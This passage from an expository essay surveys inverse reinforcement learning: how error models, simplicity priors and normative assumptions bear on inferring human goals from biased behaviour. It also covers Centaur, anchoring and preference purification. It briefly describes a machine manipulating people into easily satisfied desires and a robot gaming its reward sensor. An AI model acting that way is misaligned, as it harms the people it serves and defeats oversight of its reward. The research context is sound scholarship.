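where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. This is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it permits a divergence of 500. Two people who choose between two actions, and who each pick a different one 90% of the time, diverge by less than 2.

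The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and in the *Lunar Lander* game, Hong and colleagues simulated players who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the model of the player was small. They then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a program to imitate them. They treated this program as the true human policy and gave the learner a series of models that mixed it with near-optimal play. The inferred goal became more accurate as the mixture became more human, with no sudden failures.

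The goal in that experiment was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The learner could not have inferred anything like the profitable corridor because it could not represent one. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward function on these grounds, saying that most real problems violate it. They also object that parameters can be close together and still produce completely reversed rankings. The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other. Better error models seem to lead to better inferred goals when the possible goals are few and well separated, but nobody has a comparable guarantee without that restriction.

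### Learning the biases from data

If a programmer cannot write down the right error model, perhaps a program could learn it. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to act as the planning rule. Data alone cannot determine both the planning rule and the goal, so they looked for the weakest additional assumptions that would work. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. The first also assumed that the person's reward function was known for some tasks. It learned her planning rule from those tasks, then inferred her goals in the others. The second had no known rewards and assumed that she was close to optimal. It first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

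The researchers used mazes of 14 by 14 squares and twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal agent, five biased agents (short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and naive and sophisticated inconsistent planners), and a noisy version of each of these six. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a machine would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred goal. The average was 67.0% when the network had learned to imitate an optimal agent and stayed fixed, and 79.7% when it had learned to imitate a noisy-choice agent. Learning the biases raised the average to 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% without.

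Most of that last figure came from the assumption of near-optimality. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on an optimal agent, the score fell to 2.6%. They were also disappointed by the network. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1% and the network with known rewards scored 86.9%, and they judged this loss to be much larger than the gain from learning. Their judgement seems too harsh given their own results. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the exact algorithm scored only 71.9%, well below both learning methods, presumably because its fixed assumptions did not fit some of the demonstrators.

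Reddy and colleagues made the same trade with their players, and Banerjee and colleagues made it with their drivers. Both groups supplied known goals before they inferred anything else. That is easy in a video game with a marked landing pad, but it would be much harder in the case of the woman with the alarm, because somebody would have to find other mornings on which everyone agreed what she wanted.

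### Irrational and inexperienced demonstrators

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people can be better subjects for IRL than rational ones if the learner has a perfect model of their errors. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner tries to infer which of four reward functions she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she values speed. A driver who plans three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she values speed enough and merges normally otherwise, so her behaviour reveals more about her preference. The learner was scored by log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower is better. Its log loss was 1.383 with the far-sighted driver, barely better than the 1.386 for a pure guess among four,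 and 0.690 with the short-sighted driver.

Chan and colleagues ran similar tests in small random environments with 64 possible goals. Seven of the eight departures from rationality they simulated made behaviour more informative at some strength. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

All of this depends on the learner having a correct model of the bias. A learner that treated biased agents as merely noisy could have a worse log loss than one that ignored their behaviour altogether. But the error model did not have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better.

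Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found the same pattern with demonstrators who are still learning how things work. Suppose one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but the fruits are swapped with probability ε. At ε = 0.5, each button is equally likely to give either fruit. A person who knows this has no reason to choose one button over the other, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple will tend to press the same button again if she likes apples, and try the other if she prefers bananas. Her behaviour reveals her preference even though it rests on a misunderstanding of the buttons.

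In a grid world with 25 possible goals, a learner that treated such a beginner as a settled expert gave the true goal a probability only slightly above its initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Treating an expert as a beginner was about as harmful. The earliest demonstrations caused the most error, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. As with other biases, assuming the right kind of process was usually enough, even if the details were wrong.

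*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the 2026 study of people who are discovering their own tastes, relies on the assumption that they are approaching a fixed reward function, much as Shah and colleagues relied on near-optimality. This assumption is plausible for somebody sampling restaurants but less so for somebody choosing a career, because the choice may change what they want.

Nearly all these demonstrators are simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to score a learner's guess about a real person, the experimenters would need to know her reward function, which they could only get by making assumptions about her irrationality. The experiments therefore measure how much harm a wrong error model does when the demonstrator's actual bias is one that somebody has programmed.

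### What makes a narrow task forgiving

Approximate error models work in many practical settings, as Google's route recommendations show, and the theory helps to explain why. When someone picks her favourite photographs from a screen, the programmer can list her options, and Steinhardt and Evans accept that a model can treat her as fully informed. She has no plan beyond the click. The possible goals are few, and her most frequent choice is probably the one she likes best, which is enough for the noisy-choice model to find the best policy. An error does little harm, since she only sees a photograph she does not care for.

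These advantages disappear together in open-ended tasks. A learner that watches someone plan her working life does not know which jobs she could have had, what she had heard about them or what she was saving for. The learner's mistakes about her options alone can in some cases be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's account of a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan. Her own mistakes are also less likely to be random, since people can put off saving for a pension or stay in the wrong profession for decades. And the learner cannot safely consider only a handful of goals, because her real one may not be among them.

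The two kinds of task also differ in where the machine uses the goal it has inferred. A route planner learns from trips on a road network and recommends trips on the same network, so a reward function that is wrong in some harmless way usually stays harmless. A machine that designed a city would itself change the effects of actions, so it would use the inferred goal in a new environment. Hong and colleagues note that if nothing is known about the new environment, limiting the error in the reward function does not limit the loss in performance, because some environments magnify small errors. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that, under the standard planning rules, even a learner with the right rule and unlimited data cannot guarantee that its reward function will still pick out the right policies once the effects of actions change.

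## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Every learner so far that did better than treating errors as noise has been given extra information or assumptions. Evans and colleagues listed the weaknesses their learner should consider, Reddy and colleagues supplied tasks with known goals, and Shah and colleagues' second method assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such additions a program cannot work out both a person's goals and their errors, however much behaviour it observes. They also argued, with less certainty, that a preference for simple explanations would not solve the problem.

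### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their person acts in a world where the effects of each action are known. The scores in a reward function R lie between −1 and 1, and a policy π picks one action in each situation. If p is a person's planning rule, containing all her good sense and all her biases, then p(R) is the policy she would follow with the goal R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π, and is therefore a decomposition of it, if

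p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, give the learner the complete policy. The learner can already predict everything the person would do, so it learns nothing more by watching her for longer. Its only remaining task is to choose among the pairs compatible with that policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planning rule p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the rule that returns π for every reward function.

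A complete record of behaviour is therefore compatible with every goal. It rules out only planning rules that could not produce π from any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is. The difficulty shows up when a learner tries to apply Bayes' rule. It needs the probability of the behaviour given each goal, and when the planning rule is unknown this is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

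where the sum runs over all planning rules. The factor P(p) says how plausible each way of planning was before anyone observed the person. Somebody has to supply it, and the calculation is undefined until they do. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless one adds a further premise.

### What ignorance of the goal can cost

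A machine could perhaps live with this ignorance if some cautious policy did tolerably well whatever the person wanted. Regret measures how far a policy falls short. If V(π, R) is the total reward that the machine's policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the best achievable total, then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had studied machines whose reward readings may be false. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot cannot tell whether this reading is the false one or whether the reading it gets for baking cakes is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same result to a machine that has a person's imperfect behaviour to go on instead of a faulty sensor. For any policy π the machine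 might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. In the worst case, then, the machine loses at least half of what the worst possible policy could lose.

The proof pairs each goal R with its opposite, −R. A policy that earns a total of x under R earns −x under −R, so the best policy for one goal is the worst for the other. A policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under R, and at least one of the regrets is at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

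Suppose a machine can wake the woman with the alarm or let her sleep, and gains a point if it does what she wants and loses one if it doesn't. If it wakes her with probability q, its regret (the expected shortfall from the best possible score) is 2(1 − q) if she wants to run and 2q if she wants to sleep. The larger of these is at least 1, half the maximum of 2, and equals 1 only when q = 1/2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, illustrated by a machine that doesn't know which of two states is valuable. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is the valuable one.

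These are worst cases, and they depend on every reward function remaining possible. Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because they had allowed the readings to be unconnected to the true reward. They take it as a reason to specify the connection exactly. In a published report, a referee for NeurIPS 2018, the conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought that this part added little to the earlier theorem and that the novelty lay in the paper's treatment of simplicity.

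### Ambiguity that more observation can reduce

Even optimal behaviour fits many reward functions, but Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh, explain why this older ambiguity is less serious. Some of it is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the order of preference unchanged. The rest can matter, but a learner can reduce it by observing the person in other environments, provided that she acts optimally.

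Suppose the woman always does what is best by her own goal, and today she stays in bed. She may value sleep slightly more than running, or far more. If somebody offers her five pounds to get up, and fifty the next day, her responses narrow down how much more she values sleep. In principle, her optimal choices under every possible set of consequences would determine her goal, except for the harmless rescalings.

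This doesn't work when her planning rule is unknown. For any planning rule p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a rule −p by

−p(R) = p(−R).

For each goal, the rule −p produces the behaviour that p would produce for the opposite goal, so −p(−R) = p(R). A person with the rule p and the goal R therefore behaves exactly like a person with the rule −p and the goal −R, whether or not anyone offers them fifty pounds.

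Moving the alarm clock across the room could still show whether her errors come from habit or random noise. But each of these two error models has a sign-flipped version that makes the same predictions wherever the clock stands, and no experiment on her behaviour can tell a model from its sign-flipped version.

### Five decompositions of one alarm

Suppose the woman now sets her alarm every night and switches it off at six every morning. A reasonable decomposition of her behaviour into a goal and a planning rule might give her a reward of 1 each time she sets the alarm or gets up to run, since both serve her fitness, and 0 for anything else. The planning rule chooses well at night, but at six it switches the alarm off whatever the goal.

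Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other decompositions, which they call degenerate, that anyone can build from a policy without knowing anything about the person. The first combines an indifferent rule, which returns the observed policy for every goal, with a reward of 0 for everything. The second combines a greedy rule, which always takes the act with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the greedy pair. Its rule always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

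| Decomposition | How she chooses | What she wants | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair (p, R) | Plans well at night, on autopilot at six | To set the alarm and run | Switching the alarm off |
| Sign-flipped pair (−p, −R) | Picks the worst plan at night, on autopilot at six | To leave the alarm unset and stay in bed | Setting the alarm |
| Indifferent rule, zero reward | Follows a fixed script | Nothing | None |
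| Greedy rule, reward for doing what she does | Takes the best-scoring act each time | To set the alarm and switch it off | None |
| Anti-greedy rule, penalty for doing what she does | Takes the worst-scoring act each time | To avoid both of the things she does | Both acts |

All five pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but they would lead a helpful machine to act very differently. With the reasonable pair, it would get her out of bed. With the sign-flipped pair, it would cancel the alarm, and with the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to prefer any action. With the greedy pair, it would help her keep setting alarms and switching them off.

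Most people would rightly reject the last four rows immediately, because nobody carefully plans her evening to bring about what she dreads. But that is a belief about how people work, which the observer held before seeing the woman's behaviour. The sign-flipped pair also implies that setting the alarm was the mistake, and this conclusion is less absurd than the pair's explanation for it. Someone who thinks that the woman makes over-optimistic plans at night and really needs the sleep would agree with it.

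The same freedom makes it hard to recognise manipulation. Suppose an app plays the woman soothing messages until she stops setting the alarm. Her behaviour can be decomposed into rational choices and a goal that favours sleep whenever the app has played its messages, or into a constant goal of running and choices that the app has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar construction to show how a machine could exploit this ambiguity. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the reading in which people want whatever it has made them want, its expected reward may be higher for giving them a desire that is easy to satisfy than for serving the one they had.

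### Preferring the simplest explanation

When data fit many theories, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This preference does not eliminate the degenerate pairs, which look contrived but, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, are among the simplest pairs available.

They measure the simplicity of an object x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), which is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs x. A simplicity prior gives objects with shorter programs a higher initial probability.

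Take any compatible pair (p, R), including the reasonable one. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy π. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any pair that produces it. Now start from the policy. "Ignore the input and return π" is an indifferent rule, and a zero reward takes almost no code. A greedy rule needs a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward function to go with it says "return 1 if the action is the one π would take, otherwise 0". Reversing the signs takes a few more symbols. Putting the two steps together gives

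K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is the length of the extra instructions. The three degenerate pairs are thus within c of the simplest pair there is. Likewise, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c, so simplicity can do little to separate a goal from its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Penalising slow programs would not rule out the indifferent rule, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour a reward of zero, and limiting that of the planning rule alone would favour the greedy rule. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planning rule and the reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, one could model the woman as following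 a fixed script at night and being greedy for switching off alarms in the morning, and divide the complexity between rule and reward in any proportion.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but they don't rule out that the reasonable pair is simpler than the degenerate ones. The shortest program for everything the woman would ever do may be one that stores her goal and applies her way of planning to it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain a copy of that program plus some extra code, which would make them slightly longer. Even a slight difference in length can matter a great deal, because each extra bit halves the probability in the usual simplicity prior. A lead of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one.

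To exclude this possibility, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to claim that any reasonable pair is well above the minimum complexity. They call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A formal argument would be hard to give because they use "reasonable" to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and defining that formally would come close to solving the whole problem.

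Part of the argument is that a reasonable pair must contain more detail than a degenerate one. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must imply that anchoring exists, how strong it is for this person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also imply how much value she loses in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Her regret is zero everywhere under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

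This does not quite establish the conjecture, because the woman's complete behaviour is enormously complex too. The conjecture depends on whether her mistakes are extra information or whether some short recipe could extract them from her behaviour. If such a recipe exists, the reasonable pair is only slightly more complex than the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which they describe as an indication, not a proof, that none exists.

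Their evidence of disagreement is more persuasive. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In another, people disagreed about which choices between certain gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. If observers who know the same behaviour find different mistakes in it, the behaviour probably does not determine the mistakes. Some of the observers may be wrong, but identifying them would require a standard of rationality.

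The degenerate pairs also have a counterpart in physics. Physicists explain events by laws together with initial conditions. A rival explanation could have no laws, only initial conditions that list everything that will ever happen. It would be barely more complex than the best theory, because the shortest way to write the list is to generate it from the real laws. Physicists do not give up on simplicity because of such rivals, so the existence of a degenerate explanation that is almost as simple as the best one is not enough to discredit Occam's razor.

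Unlike a physicist, who can set up new initial conditions and watch the same laws act on them, we cannot give the woman a different goal, keep her way of planning the same and check that the change has worked. Reddy and colleagues came close when they told players where to land a spacecraft, but they had to assume that the players wanted to land there.

Another weakness is that Armstrong and Mindermann never say how large c is. The NeurIPS referee raised this about the submitted version, noting that the number of pairs within a given distance of the minimum grows exponentially with that distance. If c is large, very many pairs count as among the simplest. The referee also asked for a better justification for assuming that the reasonable pair is complex, found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing, and raised the paper's score. The conjecture is plausible, but the case for it is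 much weaker than the two-line proof that any goal fits any behaviour.

### Choosing a different language

Complexity also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a million characters to write. A simplicity prior in that language would favour the reasonable pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their results to "reasonable" languages. In such a language, converting any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its sign-flipped version, adds at most c to its length. The invented language fails this test because reversing the signs would add almost a million characters. They admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, and that how small c must be is partly a matter of intuition. But the invented language is of little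 use to a learner, because its designer had to know the right answer first.

### How people manage to read each other

People constantly judge each other's goals and lapses, and they often agree. Most of Evans and colleagues' participants easily recognised that Alice had given in to temptation. If the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals, this agreement needs an explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Since people reach similar conclusions, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These are normative assumptions, premises about what counts as a goal or an error. For example, most people assume that others want something, which rules out the indifferent decomposition of the alarm. They also assume that others do not systematically seek what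 they dislike, which rules out the anti-greedy and sign-flipped decompositions. Ruling out the greedy decomposition takes a further assumption, that people sometimes fail to do what they want.

What people say about their goals is also behaviour, so it counts as evidence about those goals only under assumptions about the speaker. This holds even if children learn to read other people from experience, including from what adults tell them. When a father explains that he meant to get up early and overslept, his child has to assume that he is sincere and knows his own mind. The father may have better evidence from introspection, but an outside observer has no access to it, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

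The reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are correct. The assumptions also seem to settle only some cases. People who share them can tell that someone who locked themselves out wanted to get in, but they can still disagree about whether the woman should run or sleep.

Another NeurIPS referee complained that the paper involved no human participants, and that existing methods perform well enough, with some guarantees, despite the ambiguity. That is fair for many narrow tasks. These methods succeed because they assume that people mostly choose well, which is a normative assumption, though a good one for drivers commuting to work. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few weak assumptions about goals and planning, together with enough data, will determine the rest. Researchers have since proposed several such assumptions.

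### Better prediction without a verdict on errors

No learner has anybody's complete policy, but researchers have built increasingly good approximations to how people behave in general. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The further training scored Centaur only on how well it predicted participants' responses.

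Centaur was tested on the tenth of participants held back from training. Its log loss, a measure of error, was 0.44 on their actual responses, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the response that people actually made a probability of 64%, and the psychologists' models gave it 57%. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

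Centaur also predicted responses in experiments that were not in its training data. In one, a game about choosing spaceships to find treasure was changed to use magic carpets instead, and Centaur scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a psychological model of the task. On people's answers to logic questions from a law school admission test, it scored 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama.

Training Centaur did not require anyone to say which choices were mistakes. A participant's careless answer was as good for training as her sensible one, because the program was trained to predict both. Like the indifferent planning rule, Centaur reproduces behaviour without anyone having specified a goal. It may represent people's goals internally, but nothing in its training labels them as goals.

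Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation of how people choose between two products rated by four experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not, a method called scientific regret minimization ("regret" here means a missed prediction). In the improved model, which fits the data about as well as Centaur does, people weigh the number of favourable ratings against the opinion of the most reliable expert. This could be a useful part of an error model, but it does not establish whether going with the majority against the best expert is a mistake.

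Many cognitive scientists think that Binz and colleagues claimed too much for Centaur. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested it and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Wei Liu and Nai Ding reported in December 2025 that it was poor at grasping the intent behind questions, according to SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability To Think Like Humans?*. These findings limit how far anyone can trust Centaur as a stand-in for a human participant, and its test scores do not establish a general ability to predict people.

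Others object that prediction is the wrong goal. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction in this context was "a red herring", because Centaur was not built on any theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is on a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that a serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could probably learn to reproduce such data as readily as real data. They add that calling behaviour rational within limits means something only if one specifies the limits, and Centaur specifies none. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) also denies that Centaur is a general theory of the mind, but accepts that such models may keep getting better at predicting behaviour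 in experiments.

The case against inferring goals from behaviour alone does not depend on whether Centaur's critics are right. If they are, Centaur is a flawed approximation to human behaviour. But even a perfect model would provide only the human's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner at the start.

Some experiments have a standard of error. The law school questions have correct answers, so anyone with the answer key can tell which of Centaur's predictions are predictions of mistakes. In the treasure game, however, the chances of reward keep changing, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that there is no list of correct choices to compare with. Some players work out which ship leads where, others tend to repeat whichever choice was rewarded last time, and many do a bit of both. Centaur produces much the same mixture when it plays the game itself. To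 count errors, the paper has to define any shift towards repeating rewarded choices as suboptimal. Someone who also took into account the effort of working out the routes might call some of the same choices sensible, and Centaur's predictions would be just as accurate.

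## Errors as the output of processes that are right by their own standard

In the treasure game, some players keep choosing whichever spaceship paid off last time, and the habit costs them treasure. The learning process behind it is working normally. It raises its estimate for a ship that has just paid off and favours the ship with the highest estimate, much as it would lead someone back to a restaurant where they had eaten well. A general argument extends this observation to everything people call a bias:

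1. Behaviour comes from processes in the brain, each of which takes an input and returns the answer that comes out best in its own computation.
2. The same process produces answers that people call sensible and answers that they call biased, and nothing in the process marks an answer as one or the other.
3. To call an answer an error, one must therefore compare it with a standard from outside the process.

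This adds to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerned a learner that observes only behaviour. If the argument is right, even a complete map of the brain would show many processes at work without settling which of their answers count as errors.

Step 1 is trivially true of every process if "best" means whatever the process returns, as in the greedy decomposition. It has content only if somebody states the standard independently and shows that the process meets it. Researchers have tried to do this for anchoring, one of the best-known biases in psychology.

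### Anchoring as a limited number of adjustments

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. In their 1974 report, the median estimate was 25% among people who got the number 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and adjust it, but usually not far enough.

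Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that the laws of probability alone cannot determine how far people should adjust from an anchor, because thinking takes time. The number of computations that exact reasoning requires grows exponentially with the number of facts, so reasoning exactly about one complicated everyday situation might take longer than a lifetime. Their alternative standard, resource-rationality, is the best use of limited time and mental capacity.

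*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) uses a statistical method for approximating probabilities to model how people adjust an initial guess. In this method, a computer starts from some value, repeatedly proposes a random change, and tends to accept changes that lead to more plausible values. After enough steps, the starting value no longer matters. Lieder and colleagues found that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before that point. If every step takes time, the best strategy may be to stop while the answer is still biased towards the starting value.

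A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that anchors are typically d points from the truth, that a fraction r of the error remains after each adjustment, that each point of error costs e, and that each adjustment costs k in time. The expected cost of making t adjustments is

e·d·rᵗ + k·t

Let d = 40, r = ½, e = 1 and k = 6. The combined penalty for error and time is 40 with no adjustment, 26 with one, 22 with two and 23 with three. The best policy is therefore to stop after two, which leaves the estimate 10 points too close to the anchor. If time matters less and k falls to 2, the best policy is to make four adjustments, which leaves a bias of 2.5 points. Someone who judged only the estimates would call both biased, although in each case further adjustment would have increased the total penalty.

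Several findings fit this account. Time pressure, alcohol and having to remember other things all reduce how much people adjust. Paying people for accuracy increases adjustment when they produce their own anchor, as Americans do when they estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 212°F. Payment has usually failed to increase adjustment when the experimenter provides the anchor, which seems to count against the account, but later experiments suggest that it works with both kinds of anchor if people know which way to adjust. Lieder and colleagues say that their model explains ten such phenomena.

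Most of these findings were already known, so a new experiment is a better test. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2017), the same researchers controlled what participants knew and separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. Participants could refine their estimates for as long as they liked. They adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or been given it. Lieder and colleagues conclude that people come close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. In a summary of his research, Lieder (2020) says he has refuted the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational.

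### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

A researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour optimal. In the simplified calculation, it is best to stop after four adjustments if k is between 1.25 and 2.5, to stop after two if k is between 5 and 10, and to make none if k is 20 or more. Because some cost of time would justify any amount of bias, inferring the cost from the bias does not show that the bias is rational.

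The choice of environment gives similar freedom. In ordinary conversation, somebody who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 probably has a reason for mentioning 65, so it can be rational to treat the question as a clue, as Lieder and colleagues point out. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the number came from a wheel of fortune and gave no clue. A defender of the participants therefore has to say that their habits suit conversation and that the experiment was an unusual situation. This may well be true, but if the defender can always name another environment in which a habit would be useful, no experiment could show the habit to be irrational.

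Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the approach into a general method. The researcher states the problem that a mental process solves and the resources it has, works out the best procedure, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the two disagree. Such revision is normal in science, but it also lets a researcher fit the costs to the behaviour. The experiment on time and error limits this freedom because the researchers set those costs in advance. It is good evidence that people respond to costs in the right direction, but weaker evidence that they adjust by the right amount, since nobody set how unpleasant each participant found the effort of thinking.

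The unpleasantness of mental effort also makes it harder to infer people's goals. If a woman's dislike of mental effort is part of what she wants, it belongs in the reward function, and her quick guess is not a mistake. If it is an obstacle to getting what she wants, it belongs in the planning rule. A machine that prompted her to think again would burden her in the first case and help her in the second, but her guesses would be the same in both.

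### Two prices for a mug

Economists who measure people's welfare often deal with choices that have no correct answer, unlike the question of how many African countries are in the United Nations. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Another group received the mug first and then decided whether to sell it back for each of the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

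A common explanation is that a loss has more psychological weight than an equal gain, and the sellers were thinking about losing a mug. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that being told one already owns the mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly. They point out that this does not establish whether $7.12 is irrationally high or $3.12 irrationally low. (No student gave both answers, since the groups were separate, but random assignment makes it likely that the wording caused the difference.)

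Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to make people better off by those people's own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control.

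Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) propose a more technical version that closely resembles IRL with an error model. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model of choice that allows for distorted weighting of probabilities and extra weight on losses, then removes both distortions. The doctor treats what remains as the patient's preferences and acts on it.

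### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, inattention, weak will and sensitivity to wording belong to the shell, and psychologists can study them. The inner agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on context, but nobody explains how it forms them. Kahneman had already argued in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

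In their main example, an ordinary man called Joe chooses cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. The manager has read *Nudge* and wants to display the food in the way that best serves Joe's purified preferences. To find out what they are, she has to imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, memory and self-control and knows every published fact, and ask whether his choice would still depend on the display.

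Infante and colleagues think the position of the food might still influence SuperReasoner's choice. He knows exactly what cake does to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it, but he needs some way to weigh health against pleasure, and his extra powers do not necessarily provide one. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If rationality required a settled preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and the manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

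Psychologists distinguish System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and reflective. Infante and colleagues see no particular reason to expect System 2 to contain a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own. They are answering a defence that a supporter of purification could offer, in which System 2 is the inner agent and System 1 is the shell. They argue that System 1 evolved first and had to produce reasonably successful behaviour unaided, and that System 2 came later and seems to help when System 1 gets into difficulty.

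They also ask what the error is when people violate the standard theory of rational choice, which says that people should maximise expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that often lead people to violate it. The first is between a certain $500,000 and a gamble that gives $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain sum in the first and the 10% chance in the second.

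Let u be the utility of each prize, with u(0) = 0. Preferring the certain sum means that

u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.89u(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000). Preferring the 10% chance means that 0.10u(2,500,000) > 0.11u(500,000). No utility function satisfies both.

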